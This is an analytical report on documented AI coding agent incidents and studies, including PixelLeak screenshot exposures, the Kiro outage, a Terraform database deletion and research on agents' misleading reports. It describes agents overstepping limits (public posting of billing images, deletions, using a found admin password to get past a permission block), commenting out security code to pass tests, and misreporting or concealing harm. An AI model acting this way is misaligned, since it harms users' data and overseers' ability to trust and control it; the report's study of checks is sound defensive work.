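The developer in the "only add" case had a broken service to investigate, but agents at many companies did damage without breaking a service. *PixelLeak*, which the security company Glow published on 29 September 2026, describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organizations had exposed on GitHub, the site where many companies keep their code. The images were spread over more than 900 repositories, or project folders. Some showed customers' billing records, and others showed unreleased features.

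In each case that Glow examined, a developer had changed how a screen looked and asked the agent to prove that the change worked. On GitHub, colleagues review such a change on a page called a pull request, where before-and-after pictures are useful. A person can add a picture there through the browser, but the agents worked from the command line. According to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026), GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images until 1 September 2026, although developers had been asking for the feature since 2020.

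Saving the screenshots in the company's private repository did not work either. GitHub fetches the images for a pull request without logging in, so reviewers see a broken image if the file is in a private repository. The agents therefore put the screenshots in public repositories, which GitHub can read, and linked to them from the pull requests. In 93 percent of cases, the repository was under the employee's own username.

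Glow mentions no instruction that forbade this, only the "common sense" that nobody should post internal screenshots in public. On the evidence available, the agents overreached but did not violate an instruction. The employers very likely had confidentiality policies, but a policy that binds an employee becomes an instruction to the agent only if someone puts it in the text that the model reads. An agent at one of the 300 organizations may have broken such an instruction, but Glow reports no such case.

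Glow also reproduced the behavior in its laboratory. It asked Claude Code, running Opus 5, to change the header color in a private Minesweeper project and show the result. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that the repository was private and listed two requirements, that reviewers see the images and that there be "nothing but index.html in the repo". It then met both requirements by creating a public repository for the two screenshots. The file limit may have pushed the agent toward a public repository by ruling out the private one. Glow calls the reasoning representative of agents at many of the affected organizations, but this was one run, and few real projects restrict a repository to a single file.

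#### How long the images stayed public

Glow gives no overall figure for how long the images were exposed. The case with the clearest dates involves a software vendor whose agents began posting review screenshots publicly in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method for use on every development task as a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads and follows. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings. Glow began notifying organizations on 9 September. If the first images were still up then, they had been public for about nine weeks.

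An agent at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees had posted images of a utility company's billing records, which were still public when Glow got in touch. The manufacturer's security team had missed them because the agent ran on an employee's laptop and the images were outside the manufacturer's own GitHub pages. Glow does not say when the agent posted them.

Some people at these companies may have known the screenshots were public. About a third of the affected organizations had developers who ran gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organizations the agent found the tool itself, but elsewhere a developer may have chosen it. Reviewers could also have looked up where a picture was stored. An unknown share of the 13,000 exposed images may therefore have been public with a developer's knowledge.

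Glow's account also calls for caution because the company sells software that it says can stop agents from doing this. The Hacker News points out that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images. Glow also has not said whether outsiders downloaded any of them. Taking the images down now would not remove any copies already downloaded.

GitHub's 1 September change removed the original obstacle, at least for agents that use the new version of the tool. But an agent that loads one of the saved skills would keep posting screenshots publicly until someone edits the file, even though it no longer needs to.

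### Harms without an immediate sign

A public screenshot causes no errors, unlike an empty database, which causes them as soon as a customer or program requests a record. The pull request looked right to the reviewers because the pictures loaded, which they did because anyone could see them. If the agents had left broken images, somebody would probably have asked why.

How quickly people discovered these violations depended largely on whether some system outside the agent reported the effect. The cloud database in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, which cost $375 a month, can be compared with them, though it was probably not a violation.

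| Case | What the agent left for the user to see | What revealed the problem | Discovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's purchase | A report of the order, with the wrong total | An alert from a card app | A few minutes at most |
| "Only add" rule | A message that the work was complete | A failed start, and a crash | Unknown |
| Screenshots at the software vendor | Pictures that loaded normally | Probably a notice from Glow | About nine weeks, if the first images stayed up |
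| Oversized cloud database | Working services and no warning | A bill for $2,400 | Six months |

Some effects may never produce a signal of this kind. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's reports, an agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic, turning that code into notes that the computer skips. A developer who looks only at the test results sees an improvement. Reading data can be even harder to notice, because the data is still there afterwards. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, cite an investigation that the Australian government opened in September 2026 after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including Medicare statistics.

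Users expect serious failures to be hard to spot. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues first searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents that had handled a task in ways their users did not want. A language model picked out 4,367 such posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. They used the posts to find kinds of failure, not to estimate how common each was. That limit is sensible because people post about what annoys them, and because the model missed about a third of the failures in a check against human labels.

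The researchers then showed failure scenarios to 73 experienced users of agents. The failures that participants rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and the researchers didn't test whether participants would have caught the failures in their own work. Participants may also have rated some failures as more severe because they thought they could miss them.

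Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who merely thought it plausible. Mittal and colleagues associate this with prior experience, and people may well learn what to look for. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so the group with experience leaves out everyone whose agent failed without their knowledge. The same problem affects the study's finding that fewer participants had encountered exposure of sensitive information than any other failure. Before Glow's notice arrived, a developer whose agent had publicly posted a billing screen could have truthfully answered that this had never happened to them.

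## Cases where the agent's fault is disputed: Amazon, DataTalks.Club and a Swedish television series

An agent did the damage in every case so far, though it did not always break a rule. Three other widely reported incidents are harder to classify: an interruption at Amazon in December 2025, the loss of an online school's database in February 2026, and the deletion of a Swedish television season, reported in October 2026. In each, someone close to the events blamed a human.

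### What a case has to establish

To attribute an instruction violation to an agent, the evidence has to establish three things:

1. Someone gave the agent an explicit instruction, and a record of it survives.
2. The agent carried out the forbidden action. A log is the best evidence, but an admission by a company that holds the records will do.
3. No person with the authority to lift the rule approved the action in between.

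The Replit deletion meets these conditions reasonably well. The freeze appears in Lemkin's screenshots, Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent deleted the data, and nobody claims that Lemkin approved it. Even when a case meets all three conditions, the user can be partly responsible for the loss, for instance if he kept no backups.

### Amazon and the deleted environment

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, launched in July 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers, and that this had interrupted the system for 13 hours in mid-December. According to Reuters's summary, the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and other parts that a service runs on.

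Deleting and recreating an environment is a common repair because a fresh copy doesn't have the old faults. It is a poor choice for a live service because customers can't use the service until the new copy works, and rebuilding might take most of a day even if the deletion takes only a minute.

Amazon published a rebuttal that acknowledged an interruption but attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and only in one of the company's 39 regions. The Decoder adds that the region was in mainland China. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption.

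Amazon calls the event brief but gives no duration, so it has neither confirmed nor corrected the 13-hour figure. The two descriptions are compatible, because few customers would complain about losing their spending charts for half a day, even though 13 hours is a long time for a cloud service to be down.

#### What the access settings explain

On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and Kiro presumably worked with the same permissions. Amazon argues that it was a coincidence that AI was involved, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

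That is right about access, since any program running under that role could have deleted the environment. But an ordinary script with the same permissions would have done so only if its author had written that step into it, whereas Kiro, if the Financial Times is right, chose deletion as the way to fix the problem. Gizmodo similarly points out that an agent made this error, even though a person could have made it too.

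Even so, the case fails the first condition, because no source reports that anyone told Kiro not to delete the environment. The nearest thing to a rule is that Kiro by default asks for authorization before taking any action, according to an AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If Kiro had skipped that request, the case would resemble Operator buying eggs without confirmation. However, the spokesperson also said that users configure which actions Kiro may take. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Stack, that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". The engineers had probably switched the requests off or approved the work in advance, which would make the deletion overreach at most.

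#### What remains unverified

The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon's rebuttal does not describe what Kiro did, so outsiders don't know what the engineers asked for, which commands the agent ran, whether anyone approved them, or how soon anyone noticed the deletion.

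The number of incidents is also in dispute. The employees cited by the Financial Times also described an earlier outage, and three of them said it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant, according to the article text copied in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes a narrower denial from Amazon, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both replies could be true if something went wrong inside Amazon without affecting AWS or its customers.

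Amazon says it added numerous safeguards afterwards and names one of them, mandatory peer review for production access, where a colleague has to agree before someone can work on the live system. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If the colleague approves only the engineer's access, an agent could later use that access to delete something without further review.

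### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

Much more is known about the second case, because Alexey Grigorev, who lost the data, wrote a detailed account in which he blamed himself, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in his newsletter, alexeyondata. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the course platform's servers, network and database, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards.

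#### How Terraform keeps track of what exists

Terraform is a tool for creating and removing cloud infrastructure. The user describes the desired servers, networks and databases in text files, and Terraform creates them. It records what it has created in a state file, which links each item in the description to a real item in the cloud account. Three commands matter here:

- `terraform plan` compares the description with the recorded infrastructure and lists the changes needed to make them match.
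- `terraform apply` carries those changes out.
- `terraform destroy` deletes the infrastructure listed in the state file.

If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything in the description, even if a complete system is already running. If someone puts a different state file in the folder, the same destroy command deletes different things.

#### The steps to the deletion

Grigorev wanted to host a second website on AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he thought combining them would save $5 to $10 a month and told Claude to add the new site to the existing Terraform setup. The state file was on his old computer, and he was working on a new one.

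Terraform therefore planned to create the entire infrastructure from scratch. Grigorev saw a long list of new items scroll past and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he was using Claude Code in a mode that skips approval prompts, so the agent had started applying the plan while he was still reading it.

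He asked Claude to use AWS's command-line tool to identify the new items, so that it could delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it as a reference for telling the duplicates from the originals. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice. Claude then had trouble deleting items with the AWS tool and said it would use `terraform destroy`, because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev let it go ahead.

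| State file in the folder | What it listed | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| None, on the new computer | Nothing | Nothing |
| New file, after the interrupted run | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| Old file, from the archive | The live course platform | The live course platform |

Grigorev agreed to the command expecting it to use the new file, but by then the folder held the old one. The old file predated the duplicates, so the command would have left any remaining duplicates in place while it deleted everything he wanted to keep.

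Fortune (2026) names a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause, which is only partly right. The missing state file produced the duplicates, but Terraform could destroy the live platform only after the file returned, because until then it had no record of the platform.

#### The warning, the instruction and the approval

Claude warned Grigorev against sharing one setup an hour or more before the deletion, but neither of his accounts mentions a warning that the destroy command would affect the live platform. The earlier advice was still good, because a separate setup would have had its own state file and he would have had less reason to bring in the old one.

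His accounts differ on whether he gave an explicit instruction. In his newsletter he writes that he wanted to delete only the duplicates and leave the existing infrastructure alone. In the interview he recalls telling Claude outright not to touch production, to delete only the new items and to show him the list first. He was speaking from memory after the story was well known, and he does not seem to have published the session. If he did ask to see the list first, the agent may have broken that part of the instruction earlier in the evening, because according to the newsletter it reported that it had found the duplicates and was already deleting them.

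There is better evidence that he approved the command. In the newsletter, the agent announces the command and he doesn't stop it, while in the interview, the agent suggests it and he thinks, "Let's nuke it". In both versions he knew which command was coming and accepted it, so the case doesn't meet the third condition.

Grigorev could object that he had approved deleting some duplicates, not his database. He misunderstood what the command would delete because of where the agent had unpacked the archive. Salomon and colleagues propose checking each effect against what the user authorized, and by that standard the loss of the platform was unauthorized. The objection is serious, and it shows that a user's approval of a command can mean very little. But the agent proposed the step and Grigorev agreed to it, so it did not defy him as Lemkin's agent defied Lemkin. The deletion was more likely a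 shared mistake, since both were wrong about what was in the folder.

Grigorev calls the incident "my fault" in the newsletter and told Rootly that he doesn't think Claude is to blame. His post on X, as quoted by deepakness in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, began "Claude Code wiped our production database with a Terraform command." That is literally true, but anyone who read only the post would not learn that he had agreed to the command. Tom's Hardware also blamed Claude Code in its headline, but its article attributed the loss to improper supervision.

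#### How AWS recovered the data

Grigorev found out quickly because he checked the course platform and it was down. At first he expected a short interruption, since AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. But AWS had deleted the automated backups along with the database. He could see an entry for that night's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it.

Around midnight he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10 percent to his AWS bill, and got an answer in about 40 minutes. AWS had kept a snapshot (a copy of the database at one moment) that did not appear in his account. Restoring it took until the following night, about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

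As with Railway and PocketOS, the hosting company had a copy that its customer could neither see nor restore. Grigorev had no reason to count on it and spent part of the day planning for a permanent loss. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

### The television season that no AI deleted, according to TV4

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on the channel TV4 on 22 November. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the finished edit. According to the summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the agent erased the whole project beyond recovery, along with many hundreds of days of work.

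TV4 confirmed the loss the same day but did not confirm the cause. Ludvig Ternstedt, its press officer for the show, did not know of the claim about AI. Elmelund (2026), in *Medie*, quotes him as saying that the production had reported a technical fault, and that edited material had disappeared and would have to be edited again.

TV4 then investigated, and its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that AI was not responsible. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), the investigation found that human error had deleted the show, with no AI involved, and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again, but TV4 had to move the premiere to 2027.

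Other outlets had this denial by 15 October and published the original story anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* mentions TV4's finding of "the human factor" and speculates that the agent's job on the server may have included managing files. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reports human error in the line under the headline but then says that an agent wiped out the season, as another had wiped out a company's data earlier in the year. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) was more careful and treated the claim as disputed on the first day.

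TV4's account is more credible. A named executive gave it on the record after an inquiry, while the claim about an agent comes from unnamed people whose knowledge of the server nobody can judge. The evidence is still thin, because TV4 has apparently not published the investigation, which must have depended on what Mastiff told TV4, and a broadcaster may not want to embarrass a production company it works with. But a story about a careless employee and a failed backup isn't flattering either, and TV4 could have kept to its explanation of a "technical breakdown".

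The case fails the second condition because nobody has shown that an agent deleted anything. No report mentions an instruction either. Unless new evidence appears, the deletion should not count as an AI incident, let alone a violation.

### Two readings of "user error"

TV4 and Amazon both blamed people. TV4 denied that any AI tool was involved, while Amazon conceded that one was but held the user responsible for what the tool was able to do.

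Amazon's phrase can be read to mean that a person granted the access. The engineer worked under a role with overly broad permissions, and Grigorev chose to skip the approval prompts and keep his development and live systems in one Terraform setup. Both could have decided otherwise. Kiro requests authorization unless the user changes the settings, and the option that turns off Claude Code's prompts has the word "dangerously" in its name.

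The other way to see it is that the product's design encouraged users to give the agent broad access. A coding agent normally works with whatever permissions its user has, and limiting them takes extra effort. Companies also sell agents on the promise that they can work unattended, and a user who has to approve every step loses much of that benefit. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had also pushed Kiro hard and had advised its staff to use it over rival tools such as Claude Code, which some engineers would have preferred. The "user" in Amazon's statement was an employee using Kiro on Amazon's own cloud, and blaming the user protected both products.

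Grigorev, who has no product to defend, blames himself for the command, but he also told Rootly that the real problem was a process that let Claude reach production at all.

Neither reading decides whether an agent broke an instruction, because broad access does not imply approval. Crane's token allowed his agent to delete a volume, but he had not agreed to the deletion. If Amazon's engineers had told Kiro to leave the environment in place, deleting it would have been a violation even if a misconfigured role made the deletion possible. The Kiro case has not been shown to be a violation because nobody has produced such an instruction.

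## Why the violations went unnoticed during the task

In most of the documented cases, people learned of a violation from its effects, such as an empty database or a card payment. The table compares the cases in which the agent had an instruction, including the disputed one at DataTalks.Club.

| Case | Instruction | First sign of trouble | Who noticed | Discovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No changes without permission | An empty database | Lemkin | Unknown: seconds, or as long as he was away |
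| OpenClaw | Suggest deletions, then wait | Commands in the chat | Yue | Unknown, probably minutes |
| PocketOS | Never guess | Unknown | Crane, apparently | Under ten minutes |
| Claude Code | Change only the copy | A message from the agent | Craig, when he read it | Unknown; the message followed a 103-second run |
| Operator | Confirm before buying | An alert from a card app | Fowler | A few minutes at most |
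| "Only add" rule | Do not modify existing code | A failed start | The developer | Unknown |
| DataTalks.Club (disputed) | Delete only the duplicates | The course platform was down | Grigorev | Unknown, but short |

Only the PocketOS and Operator cases have a documented upper limit on the gap. Logs could probably establish the gap in most of the other cases, but nobody has published them. In all seven cases, the first sign came from something other than a control built to enforce the instruction.

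### Nothing compared the actions with the instruction

The only reason that applies to every case in the table is that the rules depended on the model to follow them. For example, Lemkin's freeze was in the project's rules file, and Replit ran the agent's database command without checking it against that file. Operator's confirmation rule apparently also depended on the model.

Checking an agent's actions against its instructions can be difficult for a program. A program that compared the paths in the agent's deletion script with Craig's rule would have let the script run, because every path began inside the test copy. PocketOS's rule against guessing didn't name an action that a program could have checked for.

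An alarm for destructive commands would catch some violations, but it would also go off during permitted work, such as the two table deletions that Salomon and colleagues found were authorized. Nothing in that team's setup distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the commands ran.

### The violating step looked like ordinary work

A developer using Drizzle may push schema changes many times during a project, so the command that Lemkin's agent reported would not have stood out in a list of its actions. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, which recreates reported incidents offline, Wang and colleagues made the harmful step even more ordinary when they rebuilt the Replit incident. The agent fixed a bug and ran the project's tests, which would have looked like checking its own work to anyone watching, but the tests wiped a table in the live database.

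Reading the agent's commentary might not have alerted the user either. Wang and colleagues had a language model examine 164 harmful sessions from two of the models they tested. The agent did not name the hazard in its own text before the harmful step in any of them, although in 64 it had already read output that showed the hazard. In 15 sessions, the agent quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

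This explanation doesn't fit cases where the wording was easy to understand, such as the `volumeDelete` command at PocketOS or the comment announcing the "nuclear option" for an inbox. Yue read that comment and objected at once, but Crane had no chance to object because his agent's single request took nine seconds.

### The user was away or had turned off approvals

Fowler had walked away from his computer when Operator bought the eggs, and Lemkin may have been away when his records disappeared. Baude was at lunch when Claude deleted his notes, though he had given it no rule to break. In each case, the agent could continue without an answer from the user.

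Grigorev was at his keyboard, but he had turned off the approval prompts. Three developers on the team that Salomon and colleagues describe had also turned off approvals, because routine confirmations interrupted their work. The agents then worked faster, but the developers lost the chance to review commands before they ran.

A user who is present can still miss a violation, as Grigorev did when he accepted the destroy command himself. Yue noticed the violation in her case because she was following the chat.

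### The act was fast, or its effect was somewhere else

Craig's agent deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, too fast for him to save most of them. But speed doesn't explain how long a loss stays unnoticed afterwards. Slow damage can escape notice too, as it did when screenshots that agents published on GitHub accumulated over weeks.

The damage often happens where the user isn't looking. The agent at PocketOS was working on staging, so staging was the natural place to look for trouble, but the missing data was in production. If Craig had checked the test copy during the run, he would have seen the old files disappearing as planned. Users who have told an agent to stay out of a folder or database have little reason to keep checking it, so they may look last at the data they most want to protect.

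This explanation doesn't fit Replit or OpenClaw. Lemkin's live records were in the same database as his development work, and Yue's agent deleted mail from the inbox she had asked it to sort.

### What 20,574 coding sessions show

The published cases are few and mostly severe. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader view of everyday work. It analyzes 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 projects. The developers had published their chat histories or agreed to public logging, so private company projects are underrepresented.

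The researchers looked for "misalignment", which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. A language model read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. The model had to support every episode with quotations. A second pass discarded records that the quotations did not support, reducing 29,896 records to 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged about 93 percent to be genuine.

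The researchers labeled each episode by the form it took, and an episode could have more than one label. The table shows three of the labels.

| Form of misalignment | All episodes | In code editors | In command-line tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |

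These are shares of the episodes, so they don't mean that agents broke a rule in 38 percent of sessions. Command-line tools had fewer episodes per user message than editors did, but a larger share of those episodes involved a broken constraint. In 7.8 percent of the damaging command-line episodes, the main damage was to something outside the project, such as a cloud service, compared with 1.6 percent in editors. Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups also differ in their agents and tasks, so the type of tool may not be the cause.

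The category of explicit constraints is broader than the prohibitions in the published cases. It includes developers' preferences about how the agent should work, such as reusing an existing to-do list. One common complaint was that agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. The category also includes rules that the developer may never have stated. In the study's example, an agent changed the configuration of a login service and destroyed user data. The study describes this as breaking a constraint that the agent "should have inferred" once the loss was visible, so by stricter standards the first deletion was a mistake or overreach.

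An inaccurate report can hide a violation from the user. In 28 percent of the episodes with an inaccurate report, the agent had also broken a constraint, typically by falsely reporting that it had met a condition. These were about 1,000 episodes, or roughly one in six of the constraint violations. The developer still caught the problem in all of them, because the data includes only episodes where that happened.

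#### What the objections cannot reveal

The method cannot detect a violation that nobody noticed. If the service had started normally after the agent changed the settings file, the developer with the "only add" rule might never have looked at the file, and the session would have counted as free of misalignment. The data also don't show when developers silently undo an agent's edits.

The records discarded in the second pass may include some unnoticed violations. About 15 percent of them, or some 2,060, described an action that the developer had neither requested nor objected to. Tang and colleagues had good reason to discard these, because the language model tended to criticize actions that the developer may have been happy with. But an unnoticed violation would look the same in the conversation, so the study cannot separate the two.

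The same limit affects the finding on corrections. Only 9.3 percent of the episodes, 1,504 in all, had a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91.5 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 5.5 percent the developer took over, and in 3 percent the agent corrected itself. These figures show how much work developers do to keep agents on course, but they are weaker evidence that agents rarely correct themselves, because the study selected episodes by the developer's objection. If an agent fixed its own mistake first, the developer would usually have had nothing to object to.

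Most of the visible episodes did little harm. In 90.5 percent, the developer lost effort or trust, and another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those an agent exceeded an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation. Severity was also the hardest thing to label. The language model agreed with the experts on 64 percent of a sample, but the results are too lopsided for that much disagreement to change the broad pattern. A more serious limitation is that developers could object only to damage they had already seen. A wrong setting that causes a large bill six months later would probably be recorded as a harmless episode or not at all.

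Users also tend to respond after an agent has acted. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research in which users interrupted an agent mid-turn in 5 percent of interactions but objected to its output in 41 percent of turns. Objecting afterwards is enough to fix a badly named variable, but it would not have helped Crane.

Over the study period, misalignment per user message declined, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the misalignment that remained. The researchers suggest that training may reward working code more than obeying a developer's limits, because working code is easier to measure. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Developers may also have begun to write more rules, which would give agents more to break.

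### What agents report after causing harm

A user who was not watching has to rely on the agent's final message unless something else reveals the damage. In the published cases, these messages varied. Craig's agent told him to stop and read, after the task had ended according to InternetUA. Operator reported its purchase with the wrong total. The agent with the "only add" rule said it had reverted a change that was still there.

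In experiments, researchers can compare an agent's final message with what it did. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, that message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57 percent) and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37 percent). These figures describe two models in simulated incidents and are not failure rates for everyday use. They also include omissions the agent could hardly have avoided. In one replication, a mail server secretly added a recipient to the agent's messages, so an honest report could easily leave that out.

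Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides*, gave small language models tasks on test databases and compared the data before and after each trial. Of the 739 trials in which the main models caused damage, 123 ended without any report, nearly always because the agent had used up its 15 turns. In such cases the user is told nothing false but gets no warning of the damage.

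For the other 616 trials, a program checked whether the report named something the agent had changed, and it flagged 49 reports. The researchers read all 49 and found that 23 were accurate, including one that named the deleted table and added that another was untouched. The remaining 26 were 4.2 percent of the written reports. Including the trials with missing reports, 20.2 percent of the damaging trials left the user without a usable account.

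Both percentages are lower bounds because the researchers did not reread the reports that had passed. The program accepted any report that contained the short name of a changed object. If an agent had emptied the orders table and then written "I checked orders and found no problems", the report would have passed.

This lenient test probably explains part of the large difference between 4 percent and the results of Wang and colleagues. The tasks also differed. Many of the database tasks asked for a cleanup or an update, so an agent would naturally mention the tables it had worked on. According to both studies, a final message is not a reliable way to find out what an agent damaged, but their results don't support a single estimate of how often it fails.

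### How often is concealment deliberate?

When an agent's report omits a violation, the omission may be an error or an attempt at concealment. It would be concealment if the violation appeared in the text available to the model and the model still said or did something aimed at keeping the user from finding out. If the violation never appeared in that text, or the model had not identified it as harmful, a reassuring message would be false but would not be concealment.

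METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it considers deliberate, in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. It grades each one for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Examples of deception in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) include lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing methods that are less likely to be caught.

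Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. Such monitoring would have required Lemkin or Fowler to read through the agent's actions or have a program do so.

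The catalog shows that agents do sometimes conceal what they have done, but it can't show how often. METR selected the incidents because the agents had acted deliberately, so a high share of deception is unsurprising. The sources are uneven too:

- METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting after a quick review. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.
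- Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post.
- Two came from companies that shared them anonymously.

Anthropic may have a large share only because it publishes more about its models' misbehavior. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. A Claude model did the detailed grading, often from brief public descriptions, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the examples.

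This breakdown also means that the Replit, OpenClaw and PocketOS cases are not among the 44. METR drew on other kinds of sources, so their absence doesn't mean that it examined and cleared them. METR did report that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the work or appear to have finished it, which may be relevant to these cases. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

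The experiments offer more support for error as the usual explanation for harm. In 100 of the 164 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined, nothing the agent had read before the harm showed the hazard, so it couldn't have been hiding a danger at that point. The finding doesn't explain every omission in a final message, because an agent may learn of the damage afterwards and leave it out.

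An agent can also overreach and report it honestly. In one of Kaya and colleagues' supplementary trials, the user asked an agent to remove an old log table, but the database rejected the command because the agent lacked permission. The agent guessed at other accounts, then found an administrator's password in the application's data and used it to delete the table, getting around a restriction much as the PocketOS agent did with a token. Its report plainly described what it had done.

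### Concealment or error at Replit

Lemkin said that his agent "hid and lied about" the deletion, according to Gizmodo. Three of the agent's statements or actions could support his claim, and the evidence for each is different.

In one message, the agent wrote that "something happened" to clear the data, without mentioning any command of its own. If the deletion command was in the context window at that point, the message was misleading, and it would be reasonable to suspect concealment. If the deletion had happened in an earlier session that the model could no longer read, the agent may have reported all the information it had. The order of events is too uncertain to tell which explanation is right. The agent's later admission, which Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune, doesn't help because it came only in answer to Lemkin's questions.

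The second is the agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible, which is better explained by ignorance than by an attempt to conceal the deletion. Replit's chief executive attributed the claim to missing documentation. The claim also made the loss look permanent, and the agent rated the damage at 95 out of 100. An agent trying to avoid attention would have had more reason to play down the loss or restore the data quietly.

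The third is the invented data and test results from the days before the deletion. These come closest to deception, because they made broken features appear to work and Lemkin relied on them. They resemble METR's description of agents that try to appear to have finished a task. But they hid bugs in the app, not the loss of the database, and the agent may simply have produced whatever would satisfy the test.

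The public evidence about the deletion itself supports error or ignorance more than deliberate concealment, but it doesn't rule concealment out. According to The Decoder, the questions METR has proposed for investigations of agent misbehavior include which models were involved, under what conditions the incident occurred and which safeguards were active. For Replit, outsiders know the models and the missing safeguards reasonably well, but not what was in the agent's context window when it wrote its first message about the empty database. If a log showed that the context included the deletion command and its result, Lemkin's charge would be much harder to dismiss.

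## Which checks would have caught each violation

No control enforced the instructions that these agents broke. A check can block an action, pause it until a person decides, reveal its effect soon afterwards, or make the effect reversible. For example, a database login without delete permission stops an agent from using it to delete records, while an alarm goes off only after the records are gone.

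The checks discussed here all work outside the text the model reads, because a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities (Jarmak, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

### Blocking an action

Separate credentials are the simplest way to block an agent from a system it shouldn't touch. If an agent has only the password to the staging database, the production server rejects its commands, whatever the model generates. Least privilege also limits what the agent can do within one system. Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default, with wider access only for as long as a task needs it.

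This protection fails if the agent finds a stronger credential that works, as at PocketOS. In an experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an agent tried to purge a calendar, and a gate rejected the request seven times. The agent reported that the gate had blocked "every credential I tried, including the admin token from config/.env.backup". Agents seldom tried to cross a boundary, but the gate stopped them when they did. It denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. Without a gate, agents with a neutral rules file crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

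Confinement restricts an agent's commands to one folder. The program that enforces it must follow every link in a path to the file's real location, then block the command if that location is outside the folder. In the earlier example of Craig's test copy, `C:\mirror\prices\2024.csv` leads to a file in the live project, so the program would have blocked the deletion.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter checked the wording of a command and missed its effect. For example, a filter that blocks the delete command `rm` still lets an agent delete the same file with Python. A rule based on the file's location covers both methods.

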